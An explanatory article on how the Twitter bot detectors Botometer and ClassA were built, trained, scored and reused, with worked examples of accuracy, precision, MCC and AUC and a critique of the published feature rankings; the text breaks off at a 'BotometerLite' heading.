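# Botometer and ClassA: how they score Twitter accounts, how valid the scores are, and how they are reused

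## Twitter bots, fake followers and how a detector is trained and scored

Botometer and ClassA are methods for telling automated or fake Twitter accounts from accounts that people run for themselves. Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a public service that uses more than a thousand features of an account to measure how closely the account resembles known bots. ClassA comes from the Institute of Informatics and Telematics of Italy's National Research Council (IIT-CNR) in Pisa. It uses nineteen features of an account's profile to detect followers that people buy to look popular, as Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015) describe in *Fame for sale*.

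*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) compares Botometer and ClassA. A bought follower never has to write anything convincing or hold a conversation, so a few features that are easy to collect are enough to detect it. Botometer covers many kinds of bot and, in Cresci's judgement, is less accurate as a result. Cresci led the Pisa study, which may have influenced that judgement. Most of the research that uses either tool dates from 2015 to 2023, before Twitter, now X, ended cheap access to its data.

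### Kinds of account

Researchers have never settled on a single definition of a bot, and *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects several. The loosest count any account that software controls, even partly. The strictest also require that the program interacts with people, produces content by itself and tries to pass for human. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives the Twitter account @big_ben_clock as its example of a simple bot. The account, which tweets every hour in imitation of the bell, meets the loosest definitions but not the strictest, because it doesn't pretend to be human.

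*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the term "spambot" to hijacked computers that sent bulk email. On social networks, it came to mean accounts that post advertising or malicious links, including some run by hand. Sending spam therefore doesn't make an account a bot, and some bots, such as @big_ben_clock, send no spam.

A fake follower is an account created and sold to inflate a customer's follower count. In April 2013 Cresci and colleagues in Pisa bought three batches from online shops, at $19, $14 and $13 per thousand. Earlier studies had found that spammers send an unusually large share of their tweets through automated tools, but for 78% of the purchased accounts that share was practically zero. These accounts did little besides follow others. Other fake followers are plainly automated, and the Indiana group includes inflating follower counts among the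 things bots do.

Trolls, in the political sense, are people who post under invented identities. The clearest example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report, which the U.S. Department of Justice released in 2019, describes employees who wrote as fictitious Americans. One of their personas, @jenn_abrams, claimed to be a Trump supporter from Virginia and had 70,000 followers. The company also ran a network of automated accounts to amplify content, and according to an internal manual, the same employees were responsible for maintaining it. A persona written by hand, however, shows few of the traces that a bot detector looks for. Researchers have nonetheless blurred the distinction between trolls and bots. *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election*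 (2019), for example, introduces Botometer as a well-known method for identifying troll accounts.

Coordination is different because it is a relation between accounts and can't be detected by looking at one account alone. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, took the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most during the campaign and linked those that retweeted the same messages, giving more weight to obscure ones. One tight cluster consisted of activists from Backto60, a campaign for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose. They were highly organised and worked openly. Across the whole network, an account's degree of coordination was almost unrelated to its Botometer score. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, likewise found likely bots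 and likely humans working together in the malicious campaigns they studied.

### What a profile holds, and how programs read it

Every Twitter account has a permanent numerical ID and a handle (the name after the @ sign), which its owner can change. When researchers return to old data, a handle may therefore belong to a different account. Pacheco and colleagues once saw 23 accounts take the same handle within five days.

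The profile shows the date the account was created, which gives its age, and a display name, picture, short biography, location and web link if the owner has supplied them. It also shows how many friends (accounts the user follows), followers (accounts that follow the user) and tweets the account has, and how many lists include it. Users need not know their friends or followers, and following need not be mutual. A list is a collection of accounts put together by a user, so appearing on many lists shows that an account has attracted some attention.

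These counts can reveal a good deal. In the dataset of Cresci and colleagues, the 1,950 fake followers had on average about 450 friends each, and the 1,950 verified humans had about 470. But the fakes had some 18 followers apiece against more than 900 for the humans. (Averages of this sort lean heavily on a few popular accounts, so the typical gap is smaller.)

Programs collect Twitter data through its application programming interface (API), which returns the same information as the web page in structured form. Twitter limited how often a program could call the API. At the time of the Pisa study, a program could make twelve calls a minute for profiles, each returning up to 100, so it could fetch up to 1,200 profiles a minute. Fetching both the friends and the followers of a single account took at least two calls, and a program could make only one of these a minute. The data a detector needs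 therefore limits how many accounts anyone can check with it.

Dependence on the API carries a second risk, since Twitter could change the data it supplied. In 2019, according to Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) in *Social Bots*, the company blanked the field showing whether an account had location tagging switched on, and detectors suddenly lost a useful feature. In 2023 Twitter removed free API access.

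### Training a detector

Both tools use supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns a rule from examples with known answers. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes the Indiana detector's four-step procedure.

Training a detector begins with labelled accounts. The Indiana group started with about 15,000 bots that earlier researchers had caught using honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages in the expectation that only bots would follow them. The group added 16,000 verified humans. Four volunteers later labelled 3,000 more recent accounts as human, bot or undecided. When two volunteers judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A detector trained on such labels learns the labellers' idea of a bot, including their mistakes. Buying fake followers, as the Pisa group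 did, avoids this problem because the accounts are sold as fake.

Next, a program turns every account into a row of numbers called features. The Indiana system computed 1,150 features for each account, including the length of the handle and the time between consecutive tweets.

In training, the algorithm searches for thresholds and combinations of features that separate the two labels. The result may be a decision tree, for example, which is a series of questions such as "does the account have fewer than 30 followers?", where each answer leads to another question and finally to a label. The algorithm chooses the question that best splits the training accounts, then repeats the process within each branch. If it continues long enough, it will overfit, which means it will fit accidental patterns in the training data. Shorter trees reduce overfitting and can be almost as accurate. When Cresci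 and colleagues cut one of their trees from 33 nodes to 11, the share of accounts it classified correctly fell only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

A random forest combines many trees. Each tree is grown from a random sample of the accounts, and each question in it draws on a random subset of the features, so the trees make different mistakes and a majority vote cancels some of them out. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. Botometer's bot score, which runs from 0 to 1, comes from the fraction of trees that vote "bot". A score of 0.7 means that 70 trees in 100 voted "bot", not that the account has a 70% chance of being one, although the Indiana group found that users very often read it that way.

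The one-rule classifier, or 1R, is at the other extreme. It tries every feature separately, divides its values into ranges, gives each range the most common label among the training accounts in it, and keeps the feature that makes the fewest errors. It is mainly used as a baseline. If 1R does nearly as well as a forest, the other features add little. The Pisa group did something close to this when it tested rules of thumb from bloggers and marketing firms. One rule, that a genuine account has at least 30 followers, classified 88.1% of the accounts correctly in a set that was half fake. The full 22-criterion checklist that included this rule classified 54.8% correctly.

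The last step is to test the detector on accounts that were not used to train it. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the dataset into, say, five parts, trains the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Varol and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.95 this way (the AUC, explained below, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector). The AUC fell to 0.85 when they tested the detector trained on the honeypot bots against the newer accounts that the volunteers had labelled. Cross-validation measures how well a detector classifies accounts similar to those in its training data, so a detector that scores well may do worse as bots change.

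### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a detector labels 500 accounts, of which 100 are bots. The counts are invented.

| | Labelled "bot" | Labelled "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a bot | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Really human | 40 (false positives, FP) | 360 (true negatives, TN) | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of all accounts labelled correctly: (80 + 360) / 500 = 0.88. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that labelled every account human would still score 0.80.

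Precision is the share of accounts labelled "bot" that are bots, which is 80 / 120 = 0.67 in the invented example. Recall is the share of bots that the detector catches, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. A detector can score high on one and low on the other. The 22-point checklist had a precision of 0.974 and a recall of 0.062, so it was nearly always right when it flagged an account as fake, but it missed 94% of the fakes. Some studies combine the two into an F-measure, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 in the invented example.

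The false positive rate is the share of humans whom the detector wrongly labels as bots, here 40 / 400 = 0.10. People sometimes confuse it with the share of "bot" labels that are wrong, which is one in three in the table. Unlike the false positive rate, that share depends on how common bots are among the accounts tested.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells at once:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{B \times H \times b \times h}}$$

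Here $B$ and $H$ are the numbers of real bots and real humans (100 and 400 in the table), and $b$ and $h$ are the numbers of accounts labelled "bot" and "human" (120 and 380). The coefficient ranges from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right, and 0 is no better than chance. For the counts above it is 28,000 / 42,708, or 0.66. The Pisa group preferred it to the other measures for ranking its classifiers. The 30-follower rule scored 0.768 and the full checklist 0.175.

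All of these numbers depend on a cut-off, the Botometer score above which an account counts as a bot. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also mislabels more humans. Researchers have chosen very different cut-offs. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) cites values from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, so it repeats its own comparison of bots and humans at every step of 0.1 in that range.

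The area under the curve (AUC) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of cut-off. The curve, called the receiver operating characteristic, plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The table gives one point on it, a recall of 0.80 at a false positive rate of 0.10. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting half. If three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three humans score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A high AUC means that the detector ranks accounts well, but not that any particular cut-off is sensible.

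### Why a score ends up serving other purposes

People who study propaganda or health rumours usually want to know who is behind the accounts that spread them but have no way to find out. Botometer offered a free score for almost any public account, through a website or an API. By early 2019 it was handling more than a quarter of a million requests a day, Yang and colleagues reported that year. When a score is this easy to get, people will use it in place of things that are harder to measure.

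*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) uses automation scores as a proxy for inauthenticity in the 2019 UK election debate. In the Backto60 cluster of pension campaigners, the scores rose with the degree of coordination, and the study suggests that the campaigners may have automated some of their activity. But real campaigners can use scheduling tools, so automation would not make them inauthentic. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) drew on stored Botometer scores for 28,900 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19. Of the accounts with the top 1% of scores, 17.8% had a word such as "bot", "preprint" or "medrxiv" in their names. Many of the high scorers were open, harmless feeds of new papers, so here too a high score did not imply deceit.

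Features are even easier to reuse than scores because they aren't tied to the original labels. A researcher can keep the nineteen ClassA features, replace "fake follower" and "human" with two other categories, and retrain the classifier. Researchers in Pisa later did this to look for people who follow many bots. The features' accuracy on bought followers didn't guarantee accuracy on the new task, which needed its own labels and tests.

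## ClassA: nineteen features read from an account's profile

By 2012 bloggers and marketing firms were estimating how many of a politician's Twitter followers were fake, usually without testing their methods. Cresci and colleagues set out to test these methods, and ClassA came out of that work. For the tests, they needed a large set of accounts they already knew to be human or fake.

### The training accounts

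The human accounts came from two sources. In December 2012 the group opened an account called @TheFakeProject, with the motto "Follow me only if you are NOT a fake", and asked journalists and other researchers to publicise it. Within twelve days it had 574 followers. The group sent each one a link to its own CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) and kept the 469 accounts that solved it.

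The other 1,481 humans came from about 84,000 accounts that had tweeted with the hashtag #elezioni2013 around the Italian general election of February 2013. The researchers removed politicians, parties, journalists and bloggers, which left about 40,000 accounts, and drew a sample of 1,488. Two sociologists spent roughly two months examining the sampled accounts' profiles and tweets, and the researchers kept only the accounts that both judged human.

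Neither source is representative of Twitter users. The volunteers included many researchers, journalists and social media experts, and the election accounts belonged to Italians with a strong interest in politics. The group also discarded election accounts that had no biography or no picture. *A Fake Follower Story* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2014), an earlier technical report on the same accounts, found that 144 of the 1,950 humans had no biography, against 617 of the 1,950 fakes. If the filter worked as the group describes, all 144 were volunteers from @TheFakeProject, so 31% of the volunteers lacked a biography, almost the same as the 32% of fakes. The apparent difference in biographies between humans and fakes would then come entirely from the filter, although this is an inference from the published counts and the group did not report it as a finding.

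The researchers ordered 1,000 fake accounts from each of three shops. Two shops delivered more, 1,169 and 1,337, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third shop's accounts almost immediately, leaving 845. Of these 3,351 accounts, the researchers drew 1,950 at random to match the number of humans, and later used the other 1,401 for testing. Nobody knew the true proportion of fakes among followers, so they trained on mixtures from 5% to 95% fake and got the best results with an even split.

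### Why the rules of thumb failed

Marco Camisani-Calzolari devised the 22-criterion checklist mentioned earlier and applied it in 2012 to the followers of Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. An account earns "human" points for each criterion it meets and "bot" points for most of those it fails. A total above zero means human, a total from 0 to −4 is neutral, and anything lower means bot. When Cresci and colleagues ran the checklist on all 3,351 fakes, it labelled 2,889 of them human, 277 neutral and only 185 bots.

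The fakes did well because many of the criteria are easy to meet. All 1,950 fakes in the training set had a name, 1,948 had a picture and 1,857 had used punctuation. One blogger's rule treats tweets sent from anywhere but the Twitter website as a sign of a bot, but 1,917 of the 1,950 humans had sent at least one such tweet, compared with 429 of the fakes. The rule was wrong for 88% of the accounts, so reversing it would have worked about as well as the rule that a genuine account has at least 30 followers.

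Other rules used a sensible property with a poor threshold. The marketing firm Socialbakers counted an account as suspicious if it had never tweeted, but only 84 of the fakes had never tweeted. The group compared this rule with the number of tweets by calculating information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In a set that is half fake, it runs from 0, when the feature reveals nothing about the label, to 1, when the feature fully determines it. The rule scored 0.02 and the number of tweets scored 0.621. Whether an account had ever used a hashtag scored 0.1, while its hashtag use measured as a number scored 0.677. A learning algorithm that receives the number can find a useful threshold.

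The group also borrowed features from two academic studies of spam, by Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna and by Yang, Harkreader and Gu (not the Yang who worked on Botometer). These features did much better than the rules. The most informative was the bidirectional link ratio, the share of an account's friends who follow it back, with an information gain of 0.905. The fakes had far more friends than followers, so few of those friends can have followed them back. When the researchers trained a small decision tree without this ratio, its MCC fell from 0.966 to 0.866, even though the tree grew from 11 nodes to 37.

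### Sorting features by the cost of the data

A program has to download an account's friends and followers to compute the bidirectional link ratio. Cresci and colleagues therefore sorted their rules and features by the data each one requires. ClassA features need only the profile, ClassB features need the account's tweets, and ClassC features need its friends and followers. A classifier belongs to the class of the feature whose data takes the most work to collect.

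Under the call limits that the group reports, a politician with 100,000 followers would need the following times to check them all.

| | Data for each follower | Calls needed | Calls per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassA | Profile | 1,000 | 12 | About 83 minutes |
| ClassB | Tweets | At least 100,000 | 12 | At least 5.8 days |
| ClassC | Friends and followers | At least 200,000 | 1 | At least 139 days |

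ClassA is so much cheaper because one call covered 100 profiles, whereas a call for tweets covered a single account and returned up to 200 of them. Twitter released no more than 3,200 tweets per account, so the worst case was sixteen calls each, or 93 days in all. ClassC has no fixed upper limit, because each call returned at most 5,000 friends or followers and an account could have millions. (Downloading the politician's own list of followers takes another 20 calls, whichever class of features comes next.)

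Even with ClassA, checking the followers of the largest accounts would have been slow. The singer Katy Perry had the most followers on Twitter at the time, about 60 million, and by the same calculation, fetching their profiles would have taken nearly five weeks.

Twitter later changed the limits, which narrowed the gap between ClassA and ClassB. *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots* (De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli, 2025; first published in 2021) gives a limit of 1,500 calls for tweets every 15 minutes, each returning up to 100 tweets. At that rate, the minimum time for ClassB drops from 5.8 days to about 17 hours. The minimum for ClassC stays at 139 days because a program could still make only one call a minute for friends or followers.

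Profile features are easy to collect, but the sellers of fake followers can imitate them. Adding a biography takes a moment, whereas persuading real people to follow a fake account back is hard. Cresci and colleagues suggest using ClassA to find the suspicious followers and then using features that are harder to collect to check those accounts.

### The nineteen features

Six of the ClassA features are numbers and thirteen are yes-or-no properties. The table lists them in the order of importance that the group published in 2015. The counts, from the 2014 report, show how many of the 1,950 human accounts and 1,950 fake accounts had each yes-or-no property.

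| Feature | Humans | Fakes | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends / followers² | number | number | 1.000 |
| Age of the account | number | number | 0.919 |
| Number of tweets | number | number | 0.816 |
| Has a name | 1,950 | 1,950 | 0.782 |
| Number of friends | number | number | 0.781 |
| Has a web link | 697 | 55 | 0.768 |
| Following rate (friends / age) | number | number | 0.765 |
| Still has the default picture after two months | 19 | 2 | 0.755 |
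| Is on at least one list | 1,052 | 57 | 0.752 |
| Has a picture | 1,931 | 1,948 | 0.751 |
| At least 50 friends per follower | 1 | 316 | 0.736 |
| Biography states that the account is a bot | 0 | 0 | 0.734 |
| Same picture as other accounts in the dataset | 141 | 26 | 0.731 |
| At least half as many followers as friends | 863 | 3 | 0.721 |
| About 100 friends per follower | 0 | 158 | 0.707 |
| Has a location | 1,313 | 1,627 | 0.677 |
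| No biography, no location and at least 100 friends | 23 | 255 | 0.664 |
| Has a biography | 1,806 | 1,333 | 0.602 |
| Number of followers | number | number | 0.594 |

The sellers had apparently tried to make the fake accounts look real. Nearly all the fakes had a picture, and they gave a location more often than the human accounts did. They mostly lacked a website of their own, a place on another user's list and, above all, followers.

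The first feature, friends divided by the square of followers, comes from Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, who found high values among spambots. Two invented accounts show what the squaring does. One has 400 friends and 20 followers, the other 4,000 friends and 200 followers. Both have 20 friends per follower, so a plain ratio can't tell them apart. Dividing by followers a second time gives 400 / 20² = 1 for the first account and 4,000 / 200² = 0.1 for the second. The second account follows people just as greedily, but 200 accounts have chosen to follow it, and the squared ratio gives it credit for that. (For an account with no followers at all the ratio is undefined, so a program needs a separate rule.)

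### Accuracy on the training accounts and beyond them

In cross-validation on the 3,900 training accounts, a random forest using the ClassA features classified 98.7% of accounts correctly, compared with 99.4% for a forest using the features from every class. The 2014 report lists 52 errors for the ClassA forest and 25 for the full one. Both counts are small, and the full feature set takes months to collect for a popular account.

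The group then tested the trained classifiers on accounts from elsewhere. For one test, it drew 1,000 accounts by picking ID numbers at random, from 12 (Twitter's founder Jack Dorsey) to the newest. For the other, it sampled 1,500 followers of Barack Obama, which is closer to how someone would use the tool. It added the 1,401 leftover fakes to both sets. The table gives the accuracy of all eight learning algorithms, with a rough description of how each works.

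| Algorithm with ClassA features | Cross-validation | Random accounts | Obama followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.929 |
| Decorate (many trees) | 0.984 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Single decision tree | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Adaptive boosting (many trees) | 0.972 | 0.767 | 0.862 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.971 | 0.551 | 0.615 |
| Bayesian network (probabilities) | 0.966 | 0.891 | 0.786 |
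| Support vector machine (a dividing boundary) | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.873 |
| k-nearest neighbours (the most similar accounts) | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.733 |

The choice of algorithm matters a great deal outside the training set, but cross-validation barely shows this. In cross-validation, only three percentage points separate the best algorithm from the worst. Logistic regression classified 97.1% of accounts correctly there but only 55.1% in the random set, where labelling every account fake would have scored 58.4%. It missed about three quarters of the fakes in the random set. A likely reason is that logistic regression adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so one extreme value can outweigh the rest, whereas a decision tree only checks which side of a threshold a value falls on. The group didn't test this explanation.

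The random forest's figures are impressive, but they assume that all 2,500 accounts sampled from Obama's followers were human. Cresci and colleagues labelled them that way without checking. More than 70% had not tweeted in the previous three months, so few would have answered a CAPTCHA. The researchers reasoned that wrong labels would do limited damage because Twitter put fake and spam accounts below 5%. But Twitter's figure was for accounts active in a given month, and earlier in the same article they warn against applying it to the followers of any one account.

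The published precision and recall imply that the forest labelled about 25 of the 1,000 random accounts and about 170 of the 1,500 Obama followers as fake. The test counts all of these labels as mistakes, though some of the accounts may have been fake. If 5% of the Obama followers in the sample were fake and the forest caught all 75, it would still have mislabelled about 95 people. The test also counts any fake accounts that the forest labelled human as correct, so the forest's score could be too low or too high.

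The fakes in these tests also came from the same three purchases as the training fakes, so the tests measure how well ClassA classifies unfamiliar humans, but not fakes from another seller. Since both test sets contain the same 1,401 fakes, a trained classifier should catch the same number in each. Five of the eight do, but the recall of k-nearest neighbours drops from 0.944 to 0.655, and the recall of the support vector machine and logistic regression also changes. Perhaps the group rescaled the data or retuned these three algorithms between tests. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the tree-based results are safer to rely on.

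### How much each feature contributes

To produce the importance scores, the researchers retrained each of the eight classifiers nineteen times, leaving out a different feature each time, and ran the resulting 152 classifiers on the two outside test sets. For classifier $j$ and feature $i$ they give the formula

$$S_{j,i} = \frac{MCC_{j,-i}}{MCC_j}$$

where $MCC_{j,-i}$ is the classifier's MCC without the feature and $MCC_j$ its MCC with all nineteen. They then added up the results over the eight classifiers, giving more weight to the better ones, and scaled the totals so that the top feature scored 1. As even the lowest score was 0.594, they concluded that no feature dominates and that all nineteen make a significant contribution.

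That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the counts in the 2014 report. Every training account had a name, so "has a name" carried no information whatever, and a classifier could learn nothing from it. Yet it ranks fourth, with 0.782. No training account's biography declared it a bot, and that feature scores 0.734. The formula suggests why. If leaving out a feature changes nothing, the ratio is 1, not 0, and after scaling it ends up somewhere below the top score. The two empty features indicate that "no effect" lies at roughly 0.73 to 0.78. (They should have equal scores. The gap between them may reflect chance, since some of the algorithms make random choices whenever they are retrained.)

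"Has a picture" and "still has the default picture" offer a check on this reading. Their counts mirror each other exactly, so either could replace the other when the researchers left it out, and neither omission should have mattered. They score 0.751 and 0.755, in the middle of the range. The number of friends, the web link, the following rate, list membership and the 50-to-1 ratio also fall within the range. Only the squared ratio, the account's age and its number of tweets are clearly above it. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Cresci and colleagues do not discuss it, but it means that the ranking is weak evidence for most of the nineteen features.

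The formula is probably misprinted. The group describes it as measuring how much performance falls when a feature is missing, but the printed ratio gets smaller as the loss gets bigger, which would put the least useful features at the top. The top three features also have high information gain individually (0.733, 0.539 and 0.621), so they are unlikely to be the least useful. If the formula is misprinted, features scoring well below 0.73 are ones whose removal improved the results on outside accounts. They include "has a biography", at 0.602, which fits the suspicion that it was useful in training because of how the group had filtered the humans.

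The number of followers ranks last when features are left out one at a time, although the 30-follower rule alone did well on the training accounts. Several other features also use the follower count, so the classifier loses very little without the count itself. Leaving out a feature measures what the others can't replace, not how well that feature works alone. Balestrucci, De Nicola and colleagues (2021), in *A Behavioural Analysis of Credulous Twitter Users*, scored the features individually for a different task, identifying people who follow many bots, and the number of followers came third.

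### Nineteen, eighteen or fifteen features

The citation database Scopus lists 384 works that cite Cresci and colleagues, and not everyone who uses ClassA uses all nineteen features. Balestrucci (2020), in *How many bots are you following?*, dropped the feature on duplicate pictures because he could not verify whether another profile used the same picture, and called the remaining eighteen ClassA-. The original study counted a picture as a duplicate if at least three accounts in its dataset shared it, so the result for any account depended on which other accounts the researchers had collected. Dropping the feature probably makes little difference, since more humans than fakes had a duplicate picture in that study.

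De Nicola and colleagues used fifteen features when they tried ClassA on newer bots. They also left out the default picture, the biography that declares a bot, and the combination of no biography, no location and at least 100 friends. The default picture feature repeats "has a picture", and the biography feature was empty in the original training data, so the shorter list may be nearly as informative as the full one. Nobody in these studies compared the two lists on the same accounts.

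The definition of the following rate also changed, though less visibly. Yang, Harkreader and Gu meant it to measure how quickly an account follows others. Twitter didn't disclose when each follow took place, so they approximated the rate as friends divided by the account's age, as did Cresci and colleagues and De Nicola and colleagues. Balestrucci and colleagues define it as friends divided by the sum of friends and followers, which doesn't measure speed. If the invented account with 400 friends and 20 followers is ten months old, its following rate is 40 friends a month by the first definition and 0.95 by the second. If both counts stay the same for another ten months, the first rate falls to 20 and the second doesn't change.

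## Botometer: from a thousand features to a bot score

ClassA uses only an account's profile, while Botometer also uses the account's tweets and its exchanges with other accounts. This makes Botometer slower but lets it cover bots that do more than follow people.

### One account, step by step

When someone enters a Twitter handle, Botometer requests the account's profile, its 200 most recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets in which other users mention it. Varol and colleagues set these limits to save time, and accepted that the features would be noisier. The 200 tweets cover a little over eight days for @big_ben_clock, which tweets Big Ben's bell strikes every hour, but almost two years for someone who tweets twice a week.

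A program then turns this material into 1,150 features, which fall into six groups.

| Group | What it describes | Example of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| User | The profile | Number of digits in the handle |
| Friends | Accounts that exchange retweets or mentions with this one | Median age of the accounts that retweet it |
| Network | Who retweets or mentions whom, and which hashtags occur together | Density of the retweet network (the share of possible links that exist) |
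| Timing | When the account is active | Standard deviation of the gap between tweets |
| Content | The wording of the tweets | Average share of verbs in a tweet |
| Sentiment | The emotional tone of the tweets | Average happiness score, from a list of rated words |

Despite its name, the "friends" group describes the accounts that the user retweets or mentions, and those that retweet or mention the user. It leaves out the accounts that the user follows, because Twitter's call limits made those too slow to collect. Botometer therefore uses the number of accounts a user follows, but not which accounts they are.

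The total is so high partly because the program computes eight statistics for anything that varies from tweet to tweet: the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (whether the values lean to one side), kurtosis (how much weight the extremes carry) and entropy (how unpredictable the values are). The gap between consecutive tweets therefore produces eight features. For the clock, the first four would all be about 60 minutes and the standard deviation would be close to zero. Few people could tweet that regularly. The program also counts nine kinds of word, such as verbs and adjectives, both as a number per tweet and as a share of the tweet's words. These counts alone produce 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 features.

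Many of the features overlap. Varol and colleagues found that the ten best were enough for an AUC of 0.9. User features and content features each exceeded 0.9 on their own, and every other group of features exceeded 0.8. User features did best, which is encouraging for a method like ClassA, at least where the bots are simple.

In the last step, each tree in the random forest classifies the account as bot or human, and the account's score is the share of trees that chose "bot". Davis and colleagues also trained six smaller classifiers, one for each group of features. The sub-scores from these classifiers showed people using the tool whether a high overall score came mainly from, say, the timing of the tweets or their wording.

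### Training data and accuracy in 2017

The first detector was trained only on the honeypot bots. Davis and colleagues warned that its AUC of 0.95 probably overstated its performance on current bots, because the training data were already old. Varol and colleagues therefore collected newer accounts. For three months from October 2015, they monitored about a tenth of public tweets and kept about 14 million English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times during those three months.

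They scored these accounts with the honeypot detector and drew 300 from each tenth of the score range. The four volunteers labelled the resulting 3,000 accounts, working from examples without precise instructions and spending about 35 seconds on each. The test is hard because this sample includes far more borderline accounts than a random one would.

The detector agreed with the volunteers on more than 90% of the accounts that scored below 0.4. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80% for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and was over 70% for scores above 0.8. When the researchers weighted these results by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts, overall accuracy was 86%. Most accounts have low scores, so this figure mainly reflects the detector's success with accounts that are plainly human.

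Retraining improved the detector, which had an AUC of 0.89 in cross-validation when it learned only from the volunteers' labels and 0.94 when it learned from both datasets. But the newer bots remained harder to separate from humans. With a mixed training set, the most common scores were around 0.1 for humans, 0.9 for the honeypot bots and 0.6 for the newer bots.

At the best cut-off, the detector labelled 15% of human accounts as bots and missed 11% of the bots. The mislabelled human accounts included those of people whose tweets came from apps on other platforms, unusually active users, and organisations whose staff shared an account or used scheduling tools. These accounts are partly automated, so whether some of the errors count as errors depends on how one defines a bot.

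These rates have awkward consequences where bots are rare. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots. The detector would catch about 134 of them, but it would also flag about 128 of the 850 humans, so nearly half of its "bot" labels would be wrong. (The real proportion could be lower, because the test accounts were unusually difficult.)

### What each version changed

| Version | In service | Features | Main change | AUC in cross-validation |
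|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | May 2014 to May 2016 | 1,150 | Learned from the honeypot dataset | 0.95 |
| Version 2 | May 2016 to May 2018 | 1,150 | Added the volunteers' labels | 0.94 |
| Version 3 | May 2018 to September 2020 | 1,209 | More datasets, new features, CAP | 0.97 |
| Version 4 | From September 2020 | Over 1,000 | Separate classifiers for types of bot | 0.99 |
| BotometerLite | From September 2020 | 20 | Profile data only | 0.98 |

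The last column is a poor measure of progress because the developers tested each version on its own training datasets, which changed with each version.

For version 3, the Indiana group designed features to catch accounts that take part in political influence campaigns. Yang and colleagues give the example of an account whose profile places it in the US Eastern time zone while most of its followers are on Moscow time. Another feature looks for signs of mass deletion. If an account's totals imply one tweet a day over five years, but it has posted 500 a day for the past two days, its owner has probably been deleting old tweets. By 2020 Twitter had stopped supplying time zone and language data, and the loss of the features that relied on them reduced the total from 1,209 to 1,160.

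Version 4 changed the structure of the detector. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) observed that human accounts look similar across datasets, while bot accounts vary. The best clue was adjective use for traditional spambots, the emotional tone of tweets for spambots that imitate ordinary users, and the ratio of friends to followers for fake followers. ClassA relies on the same imbalance between friends and followers. A detector that has learned one of these patterns can easily miss bots that show another.

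The researchers therefore trained a separate random forest for each type of bot. The public version had six types: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, financial bots (which tweet about stocks), "astroturf" accounts (political bots, including some that systematically delete their tweets) and other bots. Each forest learned from bots of one type and an equal number of humans. The researchers also kept a general forest of the older kind, mainly to recognise humans.

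To combine the forests' scores, Botometer subtracts the general forest's score from 1 and compares the result with the highest of the six specialised scores. If the result is higher, the final score is the general forest's original score. Otherwise, it is the highest specialised score. For example, if the general forest gives an account 0.40, the comparison uses 0.60. If the highest specialised score is 0.55, the final score is 0.40. If it is 0.65, the final score is 0.65. A small difference in one forest's score can therefore move an account from the human side of the scale to the bot side. As a result, version 4 produces fewer scores near the middle than version 3 did, and a cut-off chosen for one version doesn't suit the other.

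The main benefit was higher recall on unfamiliar bots. Across six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and average precision from 52% to 64%. These averages overstate the new version's performance, because two of the datasets contained bots from its training data and some datasets shared accounts. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues pooled the test accounts and removed the duplicates, recall rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%.

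In the comparison, the researchers also found 332 accounts that had human labels and low version 3 scores but scored high with the new method. They inspected 50 of them and found that most had been inactive for years, were now spreading spam, or were controlled by outside apps. The labels may have been right at the time, but the accounts had since changed. Three quarters of the 332 came from the honeypot dataset, so the researchers dropped it from version 4.

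### BotometerLite

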